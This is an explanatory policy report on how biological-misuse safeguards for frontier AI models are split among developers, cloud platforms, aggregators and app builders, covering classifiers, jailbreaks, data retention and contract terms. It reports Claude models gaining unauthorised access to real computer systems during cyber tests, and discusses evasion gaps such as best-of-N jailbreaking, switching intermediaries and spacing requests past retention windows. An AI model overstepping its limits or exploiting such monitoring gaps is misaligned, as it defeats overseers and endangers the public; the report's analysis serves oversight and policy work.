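# Who applies biological misuse safeguards when frontier AI models are served through clouds and intermediaries

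## How frontier models reach users and which biological safeguards they carry

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Current ones are large language models, which take in text and images and reply in text. The company that trains a model is its developer. Anthropic develops the Claude models, OpenAI develops GPT, and Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Biologists and doctors use these models for ordinary work, and some of the knowledge that makes the models useful to them could also help someone make a weapon.

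Developers have tried to measure how much help a model gives. In one trial described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on a rubric, and participants with a version of Claude Opus 4 that lacked safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Every participant still made critical errors, and producing a working pathogen takes much more than a written plan. Later models are more capable. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

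A biological safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with biological misuse. The developer usually designs it, but the developer is often not the company the user deals with, and sometimes may not be the company that runs the model.

### The routes to a model

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who runs it.

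Users reach a model most directly through the developer's own website or API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer has an account with the developer, and the developer runs the model.

A second group of routes goes through cloud platforms, which are services where cloud companies sell access to models, including other companies' models. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) and Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, on all three platforms and on Anthropic's own API. The cloud company may hold the weights and run the model itself, in which case requests need not reach the developer. Alternatively, the developer may run the service and use the cloud platform for login and billing. Buyers may hardly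 notice the difference, but it matters a great deal for safeguards because whoever runs the model is best placed to put a filter in front of it.

Some intermediaries offer access to frontier models that other companies run. An aggregator offers many developers' models through one API and one account, and forwards each request to a developer or host. An application builder puts a model inside its own product, such as a tutoring app or a laboratory notebook, and serves its own end users. These routes can be combined, so an application builder can buy access from an aggregator that buys it from a cloud provider.

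Finally, a customer may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. This produces a copy with altered weights, which may run on the developer's servers, on a cloud provider's servers or, if the developer has published the weights, on the customer's own machines.

The table shows what each party has on each route, as inferred from how the routes work rather than from companies' promises.

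| Route | Who runs the model | Who can read the request | Who can know the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own website or API | Developer | Developer | Developer, if the user is its direct customer |
| Cloud platform that runs the model | Cloud company | Cloud company; the developer only if the cloud shares it | Cloud company, if the user is its direct customer |
| Developer-run service sold through a cloud | Developer | Developer; the cloud too if requests pass through it | Cloud company; the developer as far as the cloud shares details |
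| Aggregator | The developer or host behind it | Aggregator and host | Aggregator, if the user is its direct customer |
| Application | Whichever host the builder buys from | Builder, host and any party between them | Application builder |
| Fine-tuned copy | Whoever hosts the copy | The host | The customer who ordered the copy, or the host |

### The safeguards and what each one needs

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a heightened set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them layer by layer. The set is now old, but it remains a good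 inventory of what a developer can do.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Refusals need only the model's weights to work, so a cloud company that receives a copy of the weights gets the refusals too. They are fairly easy to get around. Users have long traded jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that lead a model to ignore its training. The worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), many effective and widely known universal jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most models at that time.

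The second layer is a real-time classifier, a separate automated system that reads inputs or outputs during a request and can block them. Anthropic's classifiers are language models. To build them, the company sorted uses into prohibited ones, acceptable ones that are close to prohibited ones, and clearly harmless ones. It then had a model write examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

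The best-known evidence for the method comes from a public challenge in which Anthropic invited people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. This is decent evidence that classifiers make a universal jailbreak slow to find, but weaker evidence about the product Anthropic shipped. The challenge used an earlier system, and Anthropic noted that the production classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. In automated tests of the version close to release, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts to disguise 25 harmful biology questions.

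A classifier needs readable text of the request, and preferably of the reply, during the exchange, as well as computing power that someone has to pay for. Developers choose what happens when a classifier flags an exchange. The Opus 4 classifiers blocked the answer. Claude Fable 5 instead falls back to a less capable model, and users get a message about the switch, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. Many harmless biology requests triggered these fallbacks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut such fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that dual-use work, such as some virology and toxicology, remained off limits because it has both peaceful and harmful applications.

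Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored requests to find patterns that no single request shows. It cannot stop an answer that has already gone out, but it can use slower and better classifiers. It suits the threat Anthropic has in mind, a weapons project that lasts weeks or months and involves dozens of questions. It needs a history of requests, and under zero data retention (ZDR) there is none, because nobody stores prompts and outputs after serving the request. The value of this layer is less settled than this reasoning suggests. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological and chemical misuse because the company had not found it actionable enough. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, and it has since modified that rule for eligible enterprises.

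Unlike the other layers, customer vetting is meant to let people in. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that a classifier would block, so the developer grants trusted access, which lets a vetted user work with some safeguards relaxed. To do this, the developer must know who the customer is. For Opus 4, Anthropic's staff checked by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, how it handled security and whether it had kept to the usage policy, the list of uses that a developer or platform forbids. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and had exempted a few hundred other users. It also required no classifiers for Claude Gov, a product on the Secret and Top Secret networks of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. For that product, Anthropic relies on the US government to vet users through security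 clearances.

To suspend an account, a company needs one that corresponds to a particular user, and normally enough of a record to justify closing it. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. A company can suspend only the accounts it can see. A cloud company that suspends an aggregator cuts off all of the aggregator's customers at once, so it has a strong reason to hesitate.

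Repairing a classifier begins when somebody reports a bypass. Anthropic pays outside testers for such reports, up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak as of February 2026, and hires firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Its engineers can then have a language model write many variations of the attack and retrain the classifier on them. In a test on past attack data, this cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took under an hour, though Anthropic warned that deploying the new classifier could take days. Repair therefore requires a working channel for reports and the power to change the classifier everywhere it runs, even when several companies run it.

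Refusal training is the only safeguard built into a model's weights. Every other safeguard is a service that someone has to run. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to the public and Mythos, with safeguards relaxed, to vetted customers.

In 2025, Anthropic described its safeguards on other companies' systems, which it calls third-party environments. It stated that real-time classifiers were consistent and access controls uniform across all environments, and that offline monitoring and jailbreak repair covered all of them "with some technical implementation differences". In the companion report's entry for this requirement, Anthropic explained that it had documented the details of those differences internally and withheld them for confidentiality. Readers therefore cannot check its assurance that the safeguards cover every route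 equally.

Claude Fable 5.2 carries heightened biological safeguards. TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with fewer of these safeguards, for organisations that pass Anthropic's verification. OpenAI activated its biological safeguards when it decided to treat *ChatGPT agent* as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, and TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports the same classification for the later GPT-5.5 Instant. Google DeepMind will seek to provide trusted access to its frontier Gemini models through a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

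### One question, two routes

Suppose a nursing student asks why repeatedly growing a virus in cultured cells can weaken it enough to make a vaccine. Textbooks explain this, but a cautious classifier might block the question because it touches on how viruses change in a laboratory.

She first types it into Anthropic's own website. Anthropic holds her account and could already have suspended it. Its classifier screens the question and may let it through or route it to a weaker model. If the question goes through, the model answers or declines according to its training, and a classifier can check the reply as it goes out. Anthropic can store the exchange and review it later alongside her other questions. If Anthropic blocks the exchange by mistake, she can complain to Anthropic directly.

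The next day she asks the same question in an exam-revision app. The app's builder knows who she is and could filter the question before sending it on. The builder buys model access from an aggregator, which can read the text but may know only the app's account. The aggregator could block the request or forward it, in this example to a cloud platform that runs the model itself. The cloud company has the text and the weights, so it could run its own classifier or the developer's, and could keep a record under the aggregator's name. The model's refusal training works the same way as it did on the website. Anthropic, which trained the model and knows most about its dangers, may see none of this unless the cloud company shares it. If something blocks the answer, the student may see only an error message from the app and have no way to tell who was responsible.

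This is a nuisance for her, but the second route has advantages for somebody who asks dangerous questions over several months. On the website, one company holds the text, the account and the history, while along the chain different parties hold them. A user who changes apps therefore starts with a clean record unless those parties share information.

Even a company that controls the whole route to the user can fail to notice that its safeguards are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models, and that the setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging. Outside testing can catch some changes. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio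 (2026) now tests models from ten developers at regular intervals with 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, it found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts had jumped from about 37% to 57%. But such a test measures the combined effect of everything between the prompt and the answer, so it cannot show whose safeguard acted or whether the same model would behave the same way through another seller. Each safeguard other than refusal training therefore raises the questions of which party must run it and how anyone would know that it does.

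## What the contracts and usage policies require of each party

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so a developer's ban on biological weapons work binds an end user only if the sellers in between pass it on. A seller can require this with a flow-down, a contract term that obliges a buyer to impose the seller's conditions on its own customers.

The published contracts for models on Amazon Bedrock contain many promises not to misuse the models and hardly any to run biological safeguards. A laboratory can keep a promise not to use Claude for weapons work by doing nothing, but a company that agrees to run a classifier or keep logs has taken on work, and it can fail at that work without meaning any harm. Promises to run safeguards are most likely to appear in the agreements between developers and cloud companies, and the companies keep most of those agreements private.

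### Two contracts for one model

A company that uses Claude through Bedrock enters into two contracts, one with AWS, which sends the invoice, and one with Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which collects the model licences, names Anthropic as the seller of its own models, and a customer who uses them accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS's Service Terms (AWS, 2026) also state that anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock agrees to the terms for that model.

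Anthropic has a contract with Bedrock customers even though AWS manages their accounts, so Anthropic has legal rights against companies whose requests it may never see.

OpenAI sells its closed models in a similar way. They became available on Bedrock in April 2026, a day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced a revised partnership. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that the partnership had until then required developers to use Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services. AWS's listing for a later model, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*, names OpenAI as the seller and requires the buyer to accept OpenAI's licence.

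AWS itself sells many of the other models on Bedrock, including Meta's Llama models and gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. For these, AWS attaches the developer's licence as additional terms. The terms for Mistral's models, which AWS also sells, contain no list of forbidden uses. AWS's own policies and the law still bind the customer, but Mistral's terms on Bedrock give Mistral no specific ban on weapons work to enforce.

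Google Cloud and Microsoft sell Claude under contracts of their own, and AWS's wording is no evidence of what those contracts require.

### What a customer owes Anthropic and AWS

Suppose the builder of an exam-revision app buys Claude directly through Bedrock. Under the August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms that AWS published, the builder and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy when using Claude, and that policy bans weapons work. The builder must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service.

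Anthropic may suspend the builder's access to some or all of its services if it reasonably believes that the builder or any of the builder's users is breaking the policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it is not liable for losses that the suspension causes. Termination for a breach requires 30 days' notice, and the builder can prevent it by fixing the breach in that time. Anthropic would therefore rely on suspension in an urgent case.

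It is less clear how Anthropic would suspend a builder on Bedrock. AWS controls the login there, so AWS would presumably have to cut off the builder's access, and Anthropic's terms do not describe a procedure for that.

Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may look for breaches of the developer's policies as well as its own. If it detects a possible violation, it may ask the customer for information. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply. The request goes to the email address on the AWS account, so a builder that misses the email could lose access without having done anything wrong. AWS's general procedure for prohibited content gives the customer two business days' notice to remove it, but AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal.

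These terms give both sellers wide powers to investigate, but using those powers well depends on the information they have. Anthropic's models on Bedrock require a one-time usage form before first use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). The form records what the customer declares, and someone planning a weapon would presumably lie. Under the May 2026 Service Terms, AWS could tell a developer about a customer's use of its model, but could not share the customer's content. Anthropic might then learn that an account was unusually busy without learning what the customer was asking about.

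Confidentiality terms also restrict what a developer can share about its customers. Anthropic's commercial terms treat a customer's prompts and outputs as confidential. Anthropic may share them with its own employees, agents and advisers who need them, and with others where the law requires it. The clause has no express exception for warning another developer or cloud company about a suspected weapons project. The documents that the terms incorporate, such as the usage policy and the data processing addendum, may allow more. Under the confidentiality clause alone, though, a customer whom Anthropic has suspended could move to a competitor that doesn't know about the suspension.

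### How the ban reaches the end user

The students who use the exam-revision app have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's commercial terms make the builder responsible for all activity under its account, but they do not expressly require it to copy the usage policy into its own terms. The only thing the builder must tell its users is that they should not rely on factual claims in Claude's answers without checking them. A builder could therefore give every notice the commercial terms expressly require without its users ever learning that the ban exists.

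The builder would be taking a financial risk, however. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that broke the usage policy, the builder must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, even when one of the builder's users was at fault. For most claims, the terms cap each party's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but this obligation is not capped. It does not apply to the extent that Anthropic's own breach, wilful misconduct or violation of the law caused the claim.

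This gives a large company a good reason to screen its users, but a start-up with little money has much less to lose because it could not pay for the consequences of a biological attack. Any payment would also come only after the harm.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells models on Bedrock, has stricter wording. Its customers may not permit any user to break Cohere's usage policy, and a user's breach counts as the customer's own. A customer must report a user's breach to Cohere immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which can include restricting that user. Cohere depends on customers to notice and report misuse, even though it counts as their own breach, because Cohere has no access to customer data on cloud marketplaces unless a customer asks for support. Otherwise it receives only usage data, such as volume.

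AWS's general contract, the AWS Customer Agreement, also makes the builder, as AWS's customer, responsible for its end users' compliance. A builder that learns of a violation by an end user must immediately suspend that user. Because this duty to suspend applies only once the builder knows of a violation, it does little where a builder keeps no records and does not check for violations.

Customers who buy directly from OpenAI accept similar responsibilities. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is responsible for its application's end users and must not permit them to break OpenAI's policies. The agreement also allows OpenAI to use customers' content to enforce those policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over the customer's agreement where the two conflict, so checking a particular customer's obligations requires reading both.

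Some builders do pass the conditions on in writing. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) uses two links to make the models that Hyland, a business software company, provides through Bedrock subject to AWS's Service Terms and the relevant developer's terms. To find Anthropic's ban on weapons work, an employee of a Hyland customer would have to follow a link to AWS's collection of licences, find Anthropic's commercial terms there and then look up the usage policy that those terms incorporate. This may well be enough to make the ban part of a contract, but few people are likely to learn from it what they may not do.

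A developer could gain more direct rights against people it has no contract with if their contracts named it as a third-party beneficiary. It could then enforce a clause without having signed the contract. AWS gives Microsoft this kind of right elsewhere in the same Service Terms, in a clause on the use of Microsoft software in the section on Lightsail, a hosting product. The Bedrock clauses in the May 2026 version gave model developers no equivalent right. Anthropic has little need for one against Bedrock customers, because it contracts with them itself. It has to work through the builder to act against an end user, unless the builder's own terms give Anthropic rights.

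Anthropic has kept more control over resale. A customer may put Claude inside its own product but may not resell Anthropic's services without Anthropic's express approval. An aggregator that simply forwards requests to Claude would seem to need that approval, and Anthropic could make it conditional on safeguards.

### Whether AWS must run a developer's classifiers

No published AWS term requires AWS to run a developer's biological classifiers. In May 2026, the Service Terms provided that Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find harmful content, including possible breaches of developers' policies. This wording permitted AWS to monitor customers but did not require it to. The same permission covered AWS products built on Bedrock, including Amazon Bio Discovery.

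A firm duty to run Anthropic's classifiers would be a little surprising in the AWS Service Terms. The terms set out what AWS and its customers owe each other, and few customers would ask to be monitored. If AWS has such a duty, it most likely owes it to Anthropic.

AWS has rewritten the monitoring clause several times since May. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms, had captured 26 versions of the whole document by mid-October 2026 (ConductAtlas, *AWS Service Terms*). On 1 June, AWS added that it may store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations (ConductAtlas, 2026). In the version dated 9 June, AWS changed "may store" to "stores" for certain models and gave itself permission to review the text when it detects a potential violation (ConductAtlas, 2026).

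The June version also added a requirement that customers using certain Anthropic models consent to AWS sending their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. ConductAtlas gives conflicting accounts of what happened to this requirement in September. According to a change record from ConductAtlas (2026), AWS removed the consent language. According to ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, AWS kept the consent requirement and removed only a reference to Anthropic's data processing addendum. AWS's current documentation fits the removal better, since AWS now stores and processes the retained text itself and does not share it with developers.

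For those models, AWS has the evidence and Anthropic has its own contractual right to question the customer, so the two companies would need to cooperate to use both. Even the firmest version of the clause promises only storage for a purpose. It sets no standard for the monitoring and does not mention biology or the developer's classifiers.

Claude Platform on AWS largely avoids the problem. Its customers authorise AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS under its own terms and can run its classifiers there without asking AWS to do anything.

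AWS's troubleshooting guide *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* traces refusals to the developer's safety training, the developer's usage policies and Bedrock's abuse detection, which it ties to AWS's own acceptable use policy. It does not list a classifier supplied by the developer, but this is only weak evidence that Bedrock doesn't use one, because the guide is short and meant to help frustrated customers. The guide does show that developers keep some control over exceptions, since a customer that needs a use the developer restricts can sometimes get the developer's approval.

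The agreement between AWS and Anthropic could settle most of this. It might require AWS to run particular classifiers, set a deadline for installing a repaired version after someone finds a jailbreak, or let Anthropic inspect the results. It might let Anthropic withdraw a model if AWS fails to comply. It might also leave all of this to the two companies' engineers. Outsiders cannot tell, and they cannot tell what OpenAI's newer agreement with Amazon requires either. Anthropic's 2025 assurance that its classifiers were consistent across other companies' systems suggests that some arrangement exists, but it is unclear whether the cloud companies are legally required to follow it or what happens when one falls behind.

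Builders face some indirect pressure to run safeguards. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement for the British government's summit that year, lists what AWS would weigh before suspending a Bedrock customer: the severity of the violation, whether it recurred, how far the customer cooperated and whether the customer had mechanisms to prevent misuse. A builder with its own filters could therefore expect AWS to be more lenient. The statement is three years old, though, and does not require filters.

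### Amazon's safety framework covers Amazon's own models

Cloud companies also make public promises outside their contracts. In a safety framework, a company commits to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add protections when they reach a stated threshold. Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, a model crosses the threshold for biological weapons if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one, beyond what other publicly available research and tools allow. The same threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

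If testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, Amazon will not deploy it without appropriate safeguards. Amazon would also test the safeguards, and senior leaders would review the results before launch. Amazon's examples of safeguards are much like Anthropic's and include systems that screen inputs and outputs, training that makes a model harder to corrupt through fine-tuning, and a process for repairing jailbreaks.

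But Amazon makes these commitments only for "frontier models developed by Amazon", which excludes Claude and GPT. If Bedrock offered a Claude model and one of Amazon's own Nova models, and both could guide a novice through making a weapon, the framework's promise not to release a model without safeguards would cover only the Nova model. Amazon does plan to share information about threats with other developers where appropriate, through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, but this is much less than screening requests.

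A reasonable argument for this division is that a second full assessment by Amazon might add little, because Anthropic tests Claude before release, knows its weaknesses best and has its own safety framework. The argument depends on Anthropic's safeguards actually running on Amazon's servers, which the private agreement would have to ensure.

Google and Microsoft also develop their own models while hosting other companies' models, so the same question of scope applies to their frameworks. Amazon's wording does not resolve it for them.

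### Terms that prescribe safeguards

A developer can ask other organisations for much more than good conduct, as Anthropic has done. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had deliberately let the models run without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the commitments it had requested from every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

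The practices cover the whole course of a test:

- **Isolation.** By default, the test runs in a sealed computing environment with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's API, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- **A trial escape.** The model first examines the environment for weaknesses and then tries to break out, under close human supervision and again without internet access. The tester also confirms that the task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to stray outside its limits.
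- **Written limits.** Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. The tester phrases the limits as instructions, so it tells the model not to access the internet rather than telling it that it has no access.
- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor that knows the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaches them, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

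Unlike a usage policy, which lists what people may not do, these practices specify what an organisation has to build, when to check it and how it should respond to trouble it detects. An outsider with access could test whether the organisation complies, for instance by looking for an open internet connection. Anthropic follows the practices internally and resumed outside cyber tests only with them in place.

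These commitments still fall short of a published contract. Anthropic asked organisations to "commit", but did not explain in the post how it checks compliance or what happens if they break the commitment. Its strongest means of enforcement is probably to withhold the next model, which works well on a tester that wants early access but would be harder to use on a cloud company that brings in a large share of a developer's sales.

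The practices also concern hacking, not biology, and Anthropic states that they do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, because those customers already get its real-time classifiers with the model. An equivalent for biological safeguards on a cloud platform would name the classifier the platform must run, require a check that it works before the platform serves each new model, and specify who receives the alerts and when the platform must stop serving. The published Bedrock terms contain nothing similar. Anthropic is preparing companion practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards, but has not announced whether they will cover biology.

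## What the cloud platforms check, log and review

AWS's contract allows it to monitor Bedrock customers but doesn't require it to, so its technical documentation is a better guide to what it does with their text. At the start of June 2026, AWS told customers that it stored none of their text for abuse detection and that nobody would read it. It now keeps every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption, and its staff may read some of these requests.

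### How Bedrock changed in 2026

In early June, AWS still described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. Its classifiers labeled inputs and outputs with a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS looked for repeated problems in these results and could share the figures, but not the text of the inputs and outputs, with the model's developer. The checks could also cover models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock.

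Figures without text give little basis for acting on suspected biological misuse. If an account drew 20 warnings in a week, AWS could not tell from the warnings alone whether the customer was a vaccine company or a would-be attacker. If AWS asked the customer to explain, it had no text to check the answer against. It is also unclear whether any of these classifiers looked for biological content. Apart from child abuse images, AWS's only example of harmful content was incitement to violence.

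With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS, which helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews. That changed for Anthropic's most capable models when Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days, with human review. In its launch post, AWS attributed the retention and the review to Anthropic.

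A US export-control directive took both models offline three days later. By late July, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that retained data would stay in AWS. AWS has kept the old data-sharing setting so that existing configurations still work, but it no longer shares customers' text with any developer.

AWS's rules as of early November differ by model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically, and its staff may look at requests that a classifier has flagged. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and mentions automated analysis but no human readers. For Claude Opus 4.8, it retains nothing for safety review, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

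Keeping only flagged traffic would help a patient attacker, who might split a weapons project into questions so ordinary that the classifier flags none of them. AWS would then have no text to analyse later if the attacker used a GPT model, but would have up to a month of it if they used Fable, where all traffic is kept.

AWS enforces retention through a setting on the customer's account or project. Customers have to choose a mode called `aws_review` to use Fable, and if the account is set to zero data retention, Bedrock returns an error. Customers can confirm that Fable normally requires retention by looking up which modes each model accepts, but they have no way to confirm that anyone analyses the text.

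AWS's pages differ slightly on how much its staff may read. Its abuse-detection page limits any human review to flagged traffic, but AWS also tells customers that it may review their data "on any request" to a model that requires review. In practice, AWS probably reviews only flagged traffic, since reading the rest would be expensive and would annoy customers.

The same documentation says that some developers require Amazon to conduct human review as a condition of access to their models. Anthropic's private agreement with AWS therefore imposes at least one safety duty on AWS that the public contracts do not contain. It is not public how quickly AWS must review a flag or whether its reviewers know any biology.

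Indirect evidence also suggests that Anthropic's real-time biological classifiers run on Bedrock. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so if Bedrock served Fable without them, it would in effect be selling Mythos to the public. Someone must be running Fable's safeguards there, unless AWS and Anthropic are misdescribing the product. AWS does not say whether its own engineers or Anthropic's operate them.

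### Why Anthropic wants a month of text

Anthropic's covered-model rule took effect with Fable 5 and applies to Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. It mainly affected organisations that had been using Claude under zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept the text of consumer conversations.

Anthropic justifies the rule by pointing to misuse that is visible only across many requests. Its clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one of 200 would succeed about 87% of the time. A classifier that judges each request alone would miss the one that got through, but a stored history would show 200 near-copies of the same prompt.

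Retention may well help against biological misuse, but Anthropic has argued for it mostly by citing cyberattacks. One of its examples, best-of-N jailbreaking, works on biology as well as on hacking. The others are espionage and data extortion, and Anthropic had already played down offline monitoring for biology. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company did not apply the retention rule to the latest version of Opus.

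The company that holds the text depends on how the customer buys the model. The text stays in AWS on Bedrock and in Google Cloud on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS and holds the text there under the same controls as on its own API.

It is less clear where text retained from Microsoft Foundry customers is stored, because Anthropic's help page does not give the location. Anthropic probably holds it, since Anthropic manages the infrastructure that runs Claude for Foundry, while Microsoft handles login and billing. Foundry customers with zero data retention (ZDR) have to create a separate Azure subscription to use covered models.

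Where Anthropic holds the text of conversations, none of its staff can read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

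### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many companies would not accept these terms. On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under EFS, a customer can keep its logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send any flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review the material.

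Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the monitoring system raises an alert by creating a "Safety Case", which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts in its own storage, reviews them and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but cannot open the prompts or replies.

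The cloud companies run the scanning software on their platforms, and Anthropic supplies it. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, citing Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. That could mean a scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. If it covers 15 minutes of traffic, slow projects would be much harder to detect unless the system also keeps earlier results.

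In September, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window. The length matters because an attacker could space out requests. If the system keeps only the 30 days of stored text, someone who asks one revealing question every five weeks will never have two in the log at once.

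The beta covers Anthropic's own Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes it as a public beta, but only eligible customers can join. They apply through a form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, and applying does not guarantee access.

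Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until EFS is ready for them. AWS offers this on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS for internal use until 31 December 2026, which presumably excludes companies that build Fable into a public app. In June, Anthropic argued that it needed stored text to detect serious misuse, but from September it exempted some of its largest customers from having their text stored. It may have judged the risk small because it knew who they were, but a thief with stolen credentials can use a well-known bank's account too.

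### Whether a customer can review its own staff

The privacy case for EFS is strong. American hospitals need a particular kind of contract with any company that handles their patient data. Some had one with AWS, but InfoQ reported that customers did not know whether they could get one with Anthropic for Bedrock. A German practitioner called the June rule a deal breaker. Law firms and drug companies have their own rules about who may read privileged documents or safety reports. Stored text can also leak, and a court can demand it.

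Zero data retention (ZDR) can also be defended on safety grounds, because companies that cannot accept retention will use a different model, perhaps one with weaker monitoring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its retention rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, and OpenAI then kept ZDR for its most capable models.

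The problem with EFS is that the customer investigates itself. This works well when credentials are stolen, because a bank wants to catch whoever is using its account. It may also work when one employee of a large drug company misbehaves, although the company might prefer to handle the matter quietly. It works badly when the founder of a four-person biotech company is the one asking about weapons, because the alert could go straight to the founder, who would learn that the requests had been flagged.

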